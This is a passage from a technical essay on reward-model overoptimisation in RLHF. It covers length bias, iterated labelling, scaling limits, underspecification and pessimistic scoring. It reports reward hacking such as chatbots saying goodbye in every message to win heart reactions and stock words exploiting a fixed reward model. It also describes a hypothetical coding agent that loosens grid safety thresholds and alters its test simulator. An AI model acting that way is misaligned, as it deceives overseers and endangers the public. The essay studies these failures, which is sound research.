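The length-only reward was highest at a chosen target length and lower for shorter or longer answers. On WebGPT, it produced answers of 118 tokens on average, compared with 100 before training. The learned reward produced answers of 230 tokens, but its win rate was only two percentage points higher, so it seems to have pushed length past its useful range. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, since picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty led the trained model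 to write more descriptive answers instead of repeating itself. The judges may also have favoured longer answers.

Limited information in the preference data seems to be part of the cause. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation with length almost disappeared. But accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the reward model had learned little besides length. On the synthetic data, balancing left the correlation at 0.62, so an imbalance in the data is not the only cause.

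Rafailov and colleagues found that weaker models rely more on length. When they used linear regression to predict the implicit reward from the length of an answer, the fit was better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. They propose that a model with limited capacity extrapolates more strongly from simple features. However, correcting for length did not stop the win rate from declining at high KL divergence, so length was not the only feature that training exploited.

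Length bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward and length of about 0.27 to 0.47, even though developers had trained some of the models to avoid this bias. A correlation does not prove a bias, because longer answers may be better. A low correlation can also be misleading. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a correction that reduced the correlation across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation reversed and became stronger on three of four reward models, which now favoured short answers. In two cases, the selected answers got worse.

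### Experiments with human judgements

Human evaluation is expensive and too slow to score every stage of training, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore often use a language model as the judge and check a sample of its judgments by hand. For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the authors compared 200 pairs of answers from all stages of a training run. One preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. Each agreed with the judge on about 75% of pairs, and they agreed with each other on 78%. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), two experts looked for reward hacking in dialogues and agreed with GPT-4 in 97.5% of cases. These checks support the use of AI judges, but 200 pairs spread over a whole run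 are too few to locate the point where answer quality peaks.

Some evidence of a decline comes from human judgements. Singhal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dubois and colleagues as an example of optimisation that went so far that people judged the results to be worse.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which used the reactions of real users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart emoji, which happens about once in 1,000 messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted rate of heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight of this reward and showed each to randomly chosen users for at least a million prompts.

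| Weight of the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The most strongly optimised version sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user had given no sign of wanting to leave. It was applying a feature of good closing messages where that feature was inappropriate.

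This experiment does not reproduce the rise and fall of the gold score. Heart reactions, the quantity the reward model predicted, increased at both levels of optimisation. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, but they came from other reward models, trained on expert annotators' judgements. Heart reactions are only a proxy for satisfaction, and Han and colleagues warn that the goodbyes may gain short-term approval but reduce long-term use.

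## What more data fix and what they do not

People can try to improve a proxy by collecting more examples of the kind they already have, taking examples from further out in the tail, or continuing to label whatever the optimiser currently produces. The same number of new labels can help much more with one method than with another.

### More of the same

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, more comparisons raised the gold score, but no simple formula described how fast. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. Their model has a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and may move the distribution of responses by at most K nats. Whatever method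 the developer uses, the average gain over the unoptimised model is at most

σ√( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

The limit from K appeared in the cubic example, where shifting a normal distribution by m standard deviations took m²/2 nats. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit a new prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so the developer can expect only μ from each. The best possible choice is therefore roughly the best of 2pM normal draws, which on average lies at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

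A developer can come close to this ceiling by using all the comparisons to rank about √(2M) responses completely, then picking the best suitable one. Since log √M is half of log M, this reaches at least about 71% of the ceiling when M and K are large. Random label errors do not change the ceiling but make it harder to approach.

The ceiling rises slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the natural logarithm, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the ceiling by a factor of only about √2, or 1.4. With p = 1, it goes from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. If only 1% of responses suit a given prompt, the factor is 1.8, because a thousand comparisons then provide very little information. Reaching the higher ceiling also requires a much harder search, taking about 14.5 nats, which for best-of-n means some five million candidates per prompt.

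Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, enough for 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, enlarging the dataset by adding prompts rather than pairs per prompt. They then ran best-of-n on 128 other prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. The table gives the R² for fitting these peaks with a constant plus a multiple of some function of M. In the rows with noisy labels, randomness in the gold model's preferences changed about a third of the labels.

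| Proxy parameters | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The peak clearly grows more slowly than √M. It is harder to tell whether it follows √(log M) or log M, because the two are almost linearly related over this range. With exact labels, √(log M) fit the two larger proxies slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant. Every fit also had a free constant, so the results support slow growth but do not test the factor of 1.4.

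The assumptions hold only loosely. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values. A bigger discrepancy is that the training data contained no responses to the test prompts, so the theory, read strictly, predicts hardly any gain. Real proxies generalise from one response to another, and the theory represents all of this generalisation with the single number p.

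The theory is also better at explaining a limit on performance than a collapse in it. Responses without data are worth μ on average, the same as responses from the unoptimised model, so an optimiser that selects them does no better or worse on average than no optimiser at all. In the cubic example, however, strong selection does worse than a random choice, because the straight line extends a trend from familiar cases to a region where the trend is false.

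Generalisation can also make ordinary data far more valuable than the theory allows. If the model includes the cubic term, the fitted curve has a standard error of 0.25 at x = 3 with 1,000 examples. With a million examples, the standard error is no more than 0.25 even at x = 8.6, far beyond anything in the sample. The extra examples change almost nothing if the model is a straight line.

### Points further out

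The evidence about the cubic coefficient comes from the part of x³ that a straight line cannot imitate. Suppose the sampled points follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s instead of 1. Then x³ is s³ times as large, and the average square of that part rises from 6 to 6s⁶. The standard error of the coefficient from N labels becomes

1 / ( s³ √(6N) )

Doubling the spread multiplies s⁶ by 64, so it reduces the standard error as much as collecting 64 times as many labels. With 100 labels, the standard error falls from 0.041 to 0.005, which puts the true coefficient of −0.05 nearly ten standard errors from zero instead of 1.2. The benefit is greater for higher powers, which matter most in the tail: doubling the spread is equivalent to collecting 16 times as many labels for a squared term and 1,024 times as many for a fifth power.

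Wider sampling also shows when a formula is too simple. The best straight line for points with s = 2 has a slope of 0.4, and its R² is 0.40, compared with 0.98 for the original line. The new line still slopes upwards and would still mislead an optimiser, but few modellers would accept such a poor fit.

The placement of new labels matters even if the modeller stays between −3 and 3, where nearly all the original points lie. The best plan for estimating the cubic coefficient splits a third of the labels evenly between −3 and 3 and the rest evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. Each label then gives as much information about the coefficient as 7.6 randomly placed ones. But labels at only these four points could not reveal a missing fifth-power term, so the plan suits someone who is already sure of the formula.

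An engineer can often choose which designs to measure, including extreme ones. Extreme examples are harder to get from a language model because it seldom writes exceptionally good answers, so someone has to find or produce them first. An optimiser routinely produces unusual answers, which is one reason to collect labels while it runs.

### Fresh labels during optimisation

In iterated preference training, people label answers from the current language model, the developer refits the reward model, and optimisation resumes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, in which the gold score is d(α − β log d) and d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then adds

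(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

and the k rounds together give

d(α − β log d) + βd log k

Fresh labels therefore add βd log k to the gold score. They do not change the α term, so they do not reduce the regressional loss.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances of successive rounds add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to hold only up to some number of rounds, since their formula must break down at very short distances. The assumptions are strong because they imply that each round brings as much improvement as the first. With k rounds, the formula puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high, so ten rounds would bring ten times the improvement of one.

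Later experiments found diminishing returns instead. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter language model and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the last.

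Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. By the end this approach had four times as much data as the first round, so its success does not show how much the fresh labels themselves helped. But proxies trained only on the newest labels, with no more data than in the first round, also did much better than the first proxy, so the source of the labels mattered as well as their number.

In these comparisons, Wolf and colleagues restarted the language model from its original parameters in every round. Gao's derivation assumes something closer to continuing from the previous round's model. When Wolf and colleagues tried this, the language model overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's answers. Even if new labels correct the reward model, they may not repair a language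 model that has already learned to exploit the old one.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows in theory why collecting new labels on the current model's answers can bring large benefits. With enough labels per round, each update moves the model closer to the best answers, which makes the next batch more informative about them. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while a learner restricted to answers from the original model improves more slowly. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a linear class of models, so it does not cover cases where the model cannot represent the true preferences.

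Choosing which answers to label can further reduce the number of labels needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that updates the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks predict which answer would win in each possible pair. The method then requests a label for the pair on which their predictions differ most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000 labels on answers from the original model. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction in labels at the million-label scale, but this is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

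Fresh labels alone did not make this training stable, since earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer. They do not describe making the same change to the conventional method, so the data may not account for the whole tenfold saving. The reward model that supplied the labels also judged the results, so the experiment shares the main limitation of Gao's.

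*CoRe* (2026) applies the idea to video generation and continually refits the reward model on the generator's current samples, because optimisation exploits a fixed one. But refitting does not always work. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for clinical counselling and creative writing. With a fixed reward model, the trained model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 while the reward kept rising. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic".

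Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the exploits they had found, but this did not prevent reward hacking. One plausible reason is that a retrained reward model becomes a fixed target again, with flaws that the new data do not cover. Continual correction during training worked better. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of answers and could add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to reward. In the main experiment, where the reward model stayed fixed, these penalties raised the peak benchmark score to 3.92 and the final score to 3.80.

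### Regime changes and mistaken labels

Data from ordinary cases cannot show a change that begins beyond their range, but a single label from further out may. In the earlier example, where the goal drops by 30 points around M = 50, the result at M = 55 would be about 30 standard deviations below the prediction. New labels therefore work well against regime changes if the first bad candidate does little damage. A laboratory can test a poor alloy and discard it, but if a bridge design fails only after years of use, the label arrives too late to prevent the harm.

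More data do not correct mistaken labels, such as those of raters who reward padding. Suppose the raters in the cubic example notice only half of the harm at high values, and so record x − 0.025x³. A perfect fit to their labels peaks at x = 3.65, where the goal is 1.22 instead of its maximum of 1.72. If they notice only a quarter of the harm, the fitted curve peaks at x = 5.16, where the goal is −1.72. Sampling more widely or adding rounds would only make the modeller more certain of the wrong peak.

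Wang and colleagues warn that updating the evaluator and the language model together may lead both to converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. This could happen if answers that only look good keep getting good labels. The refitted proxy would then match its labels on every answer the optimiser reaches, so the usual warning sign, a widening gap between proxy and labels, would not appear.

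### How much a fixed objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. In their model, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, and the designer fixes a proxy reward for each one in advance. The system then learns how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

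Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. V₀ is the best expected reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. They think of such a policy as useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. V̄ is the expected reward when a capable system maximises an objective unrelated to those preferences. They take V̄ to be much lower than V₀, because such a system might rearrange the world without regard for anything people value. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

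The gap between V₀ and V̄ makes a collapse possible, unlike in the theory of Aouad and colleagues, where a response without data is as good on average as the starting point. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/q) · KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under an unrelated objective, and KL(a‖b) is the divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The factor q describes how achievable outcomes are. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable system will bring it about if it tries, and q is the highest of these probabilities.

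If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If q is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. One comparison conveys at most one bit, so a designer using only comparisons would need at least 4 billion of them.

A simplified case explains the factor 1/q. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into 1/q groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable. The designer does not know which one, so the proxy must pick well within every group. This takes about 4 bits per group. If rewards are independent, information about one group does not help with the others, so the proxy needs about 4/q bits in total.

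That independence is the most questionable premise. In the cubic example, two coefficients determine the value of every x, and specifying each to 20 bits would locate the peak almost exactly, however many candidates there are. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to outcomes grouped into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster share a reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The relevant q is the chance of achieving any outcome in a cluster. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be either all achievable or all unachievable.

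The bound can be much smaller if that assumption is wrong. If each of 1,000 outcomes in a cluster independently has a 0.1% chance of being achievable, the cluster contains at least one achievable outcome 63% of the time, and 1/q falls from 1,000 to 1.6. Even the extended theorem rules out learning about one cluster from another, which is how a fitted model normally extrapolates.

Another premise is that rewards are independent of what is achievable. But people have arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so easily reached outcomes may be better than average, and a system could infer something about preferences from the environment. The bound also counts all the information in the proxy, whatever its source. A reward model built on a language model already contains much information from text about what people value, so reaching 4 billion bits may not require 4 billion new comparisons.

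The paper's main example, a coding agent, probably overstates how much information the designer must supply. An outcome in this example is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them. By their own formula, however, the information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of the record. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying one takes about 20 bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost inconceivably rare.

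The theorem also requires a system that knows its environment and finds the exact maximum. Marklund and colleagues prove that some proxies containing very little information can still do better than V₀ if optimisation is weak enough.

The argument about data collection depends crucially on the designer fixing the proxy in advance. In the simplified case, a designer who could wait to see which group is achievable would need about 4 bits instead of 4 billion. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest learning preferences online, with the designer commenting as the system acts and the system asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would avert a catastrophe.

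Much depends on whether the feedback reveals the problem in time. In another of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Anyone judging the agent by these two measures would keep rating it highly until a major blackout.

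## What richer models fix and what they do not

A straight line can't match the goal x − 0.05x³, however many labels the modeller collects. At some point the modeller has to change the model's formula, and the obvious choice is a more expressive one.

### The case for more parameters

Adding an x³ term to the line would remove its systematic error completely. A modeller who doesn't know which term is missing can use a ReLU network instead. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give the error that remains. If each straight piece of the network has width h and joins two points on a curve whose second derivative never exceeds C in size, the piece misses the curve by at most

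C·h²/8

Halving the width therefore cuts the error to a quarter. For the cubic between −3 and 3, C is 0.9, so 12 equal pieces keep the error below 0.03 and 24 pieces keep it below 0.01. Real training is less efficient, and in 23 of 24 runs, networks fitted to x² had a larger error than this formula gives for the number of pieces they used.

More data improve the fit differently than more pieces do. Rocha and colleagues trained networks that could bend at most 12 times, using between 5 and 150 points from x². As the number of points grew, the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends moved to better places.

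Gao and colleagues, using a synthetic gold model, found that larger reward models also reduce overoptimisation. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, lists this among the trends that improve with size, but notes that most such comparisons cover only two to five sizes from one family. The benefit comes from enlarging the reward model. Canale also cites evidence, however, that more capable agents often exploit a misspecified reward more, reaching a higher proxy reward and a lower true one.

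In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained reward models of five sizes to decide which of two images was better, then used each one to train an image generator. People checked whether the generated images showed what the prompts described. The generator scored 74.1 before this training.

| Reward model parameters | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy on pairs from other datasets | Generator's score after training |
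|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 |

The generator improved with each larger reward model, even from 2 to 4 billion parameters, where held-out accuracy fell. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar data is the better guide. They also claim to have resolved reward hacking, but the evidence for this is weaker. With large reward models, the rewards still varied a lot late in training, which suggests that the generator had not collapsed into producing near-identical images. However, there is only one human score for each reward model size, which isn't enough to tell whether quality had already begun to fall.

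### Where the data stop

Flexibility helps much less beyond the data. Suppose the examples in the cubic case end at x = 3 and the network simply continues its last straight piece. At x = 4.86, the typical winner of a million candidates, it predicts 1.39 with 12 pieces and 1.00 with infinitely many, while the true value is −0.89. Going from 12 pieces to infinitely many removes all the error inside the range of the data but only about a sixth of the error at x = 4.86.

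Outside the range of its training data, a model's behaviour depends on tendencies built into its architecture and training, such as continuing in a straight line or levelling off. A flexible model may also need more varied data than a simple one to learn the same function. Without noise, d independent examples are enough to determine a linear formula in d inputs with no constant term. Xu and colleagues proved that an idealised ReLU network recovers such a function from 2d carefully chosen examples, one on each side of the origin along every axis. Their guarantee for ordinary samples requires data in every direction. It would not apply to a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts, because some combinations of features are missing.

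### Equal scores, different models

In 2020, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out cases. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models, so arbitrary details determine which one the developer gets.

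To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, among other things. After confirming that the resulting models had similar held-out scores, they ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Fifty image classifiers had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread shows that the training data had not determined how the classifiers would handle pixelation, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which would be most accurate on pixelated ones.

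Increasing model size and training data raised accuracy but did not eliminate its dependence on the random seed. A larger model pretrained on 300 million images reached 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated photographs, with a spread of 0.8 points across seeds. On images with altered contrast, its accuracy varied more between seeds than the smaller model's did (1.9 points against 0.8).

Reward models have the same problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and size, one for every combination of five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The smallest models, with 220 million parameters, averaged 65.8% held-out accuracy at judging summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best-of-16 summary more than half the time. This was still true at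 3 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more, so pretraining determined part of the behavior that the preference data did not.

Later work suggests that larger models vary less with the random seed, though the improvement is uneven. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word probabilities of language models that differed only in their seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones did not. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones.

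Models with few trainable parameters can also disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that scored identical answers differently, although they shared one language model and had only about 2,000 trainable parameters each. The paper attributes the differences to limited data and randomness in training. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

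### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which partly determines how the reward model scores answers unlike those in its preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. This is the limit of best-of-n selection, because it always finds the highest-scoring answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

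Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap within the pair narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of the difference between Gemma and Llama took about 100,000 comparisons, which was not enough for a third family, Qwen. Another team's pair still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserved parts of the original language model.

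More parameters may even strengthen the inherited tendency, since the difference between Gemma and Llama generally grew with size among the language models themselves. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also inherit a preference for text written by their own base model, which they rank slightly higher than other reward models do, whatever preference data they were trained on.

The experiment shows that preference data can fail to determine the very top of a ranking, which then depends on biases the model already had. It does not show that optimisation made anything worse, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer.

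### When size outgrows the data

In December 2025, Lian, Zhong and colleagues reported in *SoliReward* a case where extra parameters soon stopped helping much. They trained reward models for generated video on 250,000 clips that people had marked as passing or failing, and tested three model sizes on clips from other video generators. The margin in the table is the average difference in score between good and bad clips.

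| Task and parameters | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on other generators | Margin on other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic motion and bodies, 1 billion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 2.95 |
| Realistic motion and bodies, 8 billion | 78.5% | 81.4% | 5.51 |
| Realistic motion and bodies, 14 billion | 78.6% | 81.7% | 5.19 |
| Match with the prompt, 1 billion | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.33 |
| Match with the prompt, 8 billion | 79.0% | 63.5% | 0.92 |
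| Match with the prompt, 14 billion | 78.8% | 65.3% | 0.71 |

Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on unfamiliar clips by 4 to 5 points and roughly doubled or tripled the margin. Going from 8 to 14 billion added 0.3 and 1.8 points on the two tasks, and the margin shrank on both. Lian and colleagues suggest that the smallest model lacked capacity, while the largest had too little data and may have overfitted.

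The smaller margin suggests a possible problem but does not prove harm, since the largest model still ranked unfamiliar clips slightly better. But the margin may matter for optimisation. In another test, a change in the training method cut the margin from 3.72 to 2.97 with almost no effect on accuracy, and a video generator trained on the resulting rewards did worse on both quality measures. Lian and colleagues did not report results from optimising against each of the three model sizes.

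Three sizes are also too few to establish a plateau. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar images did not improve between 4 and 8 billion parameters, then rose 9 points at 26 billion.

### In defence of parsimony

A simple formula can extrapolate better than a flexible one if it has the right form. If a modeller fits the correct cubic formula to 100 labels in the running example, adding an unnecessary fifth-power term raises the standard error at x = 4 from 2.2 to 4.6 but hardly changes it at x = 3. Extra flexibility reduces precision most in the tail, where an optimiser is likely to end up.

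In research on overoptimisation, for example, Gao and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve that correctly predicted best-of-n results beyond their data. The extrapolation was modest, because the curve depends on the square root of the KL divergence, and that square root grew by only about 30%. Still, there would have been no particular reason to expect a flexible curve fitted to the same points to continue in the right direction.

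Rocha and colleagues claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its structure matches the process that generated the data. On an artificial wave pattern, a model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of distant queries from the training data alone. Ensembles of deep networks gave confident wrong answers to the same queries.

However, an optimiser does not always need an exact match. A network that matches the cubic goal only up to x = 3 can still lead a search to the true peak.

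Nor is the right form always enough. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the data reveal only this difference. If R = βD, the largest share of the population infected at once is

1 − (1 + log R)/R

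Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 per day. With D = 1 and β = 1.1, the peak is 0.4% of the population. With D = 20 and β = 0.15, it is 30%. Both versions fit the early data equally well, and epidemiologists have to choose between them using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus.

Shrinkage is a milder way to simplify a model than dropping terms. The modeller keeps all the terms but pulls their coefficients towards zero, which introduces some bias but makes the estimates vary less from sample to sample. In the cubic example, one can write the curve as a multiple of x plus a multiple of x³ − 3x and shrink only the second coefficient. With 100 labels, multiplying the estimate of that coefficient by 0.6 lowers its expected squared error by 40%, the largest reduction possible from multiplying by a constant.

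But shrinkage also makes the curve straighter. With the coefficients at their expected values, the fitted peak moves from 2.58 to 3.23, and the goal there falls from 1.72 to 1.54. Multiplying by 0.3 moves the peak to 4.46, where the goal is close to zero. Shrinkage helps when the simpler form is near the truth, but here it pulls the model towards the error that causes the failure.

### When people manipulate the inputs

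Penalties on coefficients also affect how much people gain by gaming a model. Hennessy and Goodhart consider a statistician who fits a linear formula to honest records and then publishes it. People who later want a high prediction can change each of their inputs by an amount a, at a cost of ca²/2. If the formula gives an input the coefficient βⱼ, the most profitable change is βⱼ/c, and together these changes raise the person's prediction by

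Σ βⱼ² / c

With coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8 and c = 2, every prediction is 0.5 too high, and each person has spent 0.25 to raise their own.

Ridge regression limits the sum of squared coefficients to some value t. When the limit binds, the bias is therefore t/c. Lasso instead limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the bias equals that limit in the extreme case where changing an input by up to one unit costs nothing and going further is prohibitively expensive. A stronger penalty lowers the limit on the coefficients, which reduces the bias because people gain less from each change. Hennessy and Goodhart describe the bias as proportional to penalisation, which is easy to misread as meaning that a stronger penalty increases it.

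Everyone's prediction rises by the same amount, so the statistician can also remove the bias directly by subtracting that amount from the formula's constant term. If costs depend on the percentage change in an input, the statistician has to adjust the coefficients instead. People still manipulate their inputs after the correction, since anyone who stopped would receive a lower prediction. Hennessy and Goodhart conclude that a statistician who cares only about accuracy chooses a weaker penalty than would be best for society.

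This failure is adversarial, even though it involves a fitted model. The linear formula remains correct for honest inputs. A statistician with unlimited honest records and exact coefficients would still overestimate everyone by Σβⱼ²/c, and a richer formula would not help, because the records contain no manipulated inputs. To correct the error, the statistician needs to know how difficult manipulation is.

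### Simple or rich, few or many tail data

The table compares a formula that omits an important term with one rich enough to include it.

| | Few tail data | Many tail data |
|---|---|---|
| **Too simple** | The model extends the ordinary trend into the tail. Held-out scores look good, and retraining gives much the same wrong answer. | The model still can't represent the bend, but its poor fit reveals the problem. |
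| **Rich** | Built-in tendencies, pretraining and chance determine the tail. Held-out scores look good, though retrained models may disagree. | The model can learn the bend. Noise, mistaken labels, manipulation and changes beyond the new data can still cause failures. |

In the cubic example, doubling the spread of the data lowers the straight line's prediction at x = 4 from 3.4 to 1.6. That is still twice the true value, but the wider data make the line's poor fit obvious. When a cubic formula is fitted to 100 labels, doubling the spread cuts the standard error at x = 4 from 2.2 to 0.24 and makes a curve that bends the wrong way very unlikely.

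If a modeller can make only one improvement, adding tail data is usually better than using a richer model. Tail data at least reveal when a formula is too simple, whereas a richer model fitted without them may look as accurate as the simpler one and fail in less predictable ways. A modeller with good independent reasons to believe in a particular form is an exception, and may need only a few tail observations to estimate it.

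### Features that nobody recorded

A more flexible model cannot make up for a missing input. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photographs did not contain, in which case the most accurate predictor for those photographs had to use the ink. A larger network would only learn to use the ink better, and nobody will have drawn the marks yet when a clinic uses the network to help make a diagnosis.

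Any model gives the same score to two candidates with the same recorded features x. With unlimited data and flexibility, the best it can do under squared error is

M(x) = average of G given x

When the data omit a feature that affects value, even a perfect learner can only predict the average value of candidates with the same recorded features. This average is correct for candidates from the same source as the data, but it can fail when the optimiser changes how the recorded features relate to the missing one. Suppose a drug's value is its potency minus its toxicity, and chemists recorded the potency and overall value of many molecules but not their toxicity. If toxicity averaged 30% of potency in those molecules, a perfect learner would predict a value of 0.7 times the potency. A search might then find a new kind of molecule with a potency of 10 and a toxicity of 15. The model would predict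 a value of 7, but the true value would be −5.

A Bayesian who considered every possible function of potency would make the same mistake, because realizability fails when the true function also depends on toxicity. Retraining with different seeds would not reveal the mistake either, since every well-trained model would learn the same average. To correct the prediction, someone has to measure the toxicity of the new molecules.

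## Restraining the optimiser and scoring pessimistically

More data and richer models can reduce a proxy's errors in the tail, but they rarely guarantee that none remain. A developer can instead accept that the proxy will be wrong there, and either limit how far the optimiser moves from ordinary candidates or lower the scores of unfamiliar ones. In the cubic example, where the goal is x − 0.05x³ and the fitted line is 0.85x, a suitable limit on x is enough to make the line useful, but it is hard to know where to set that limit.

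### Choosing at random from the top

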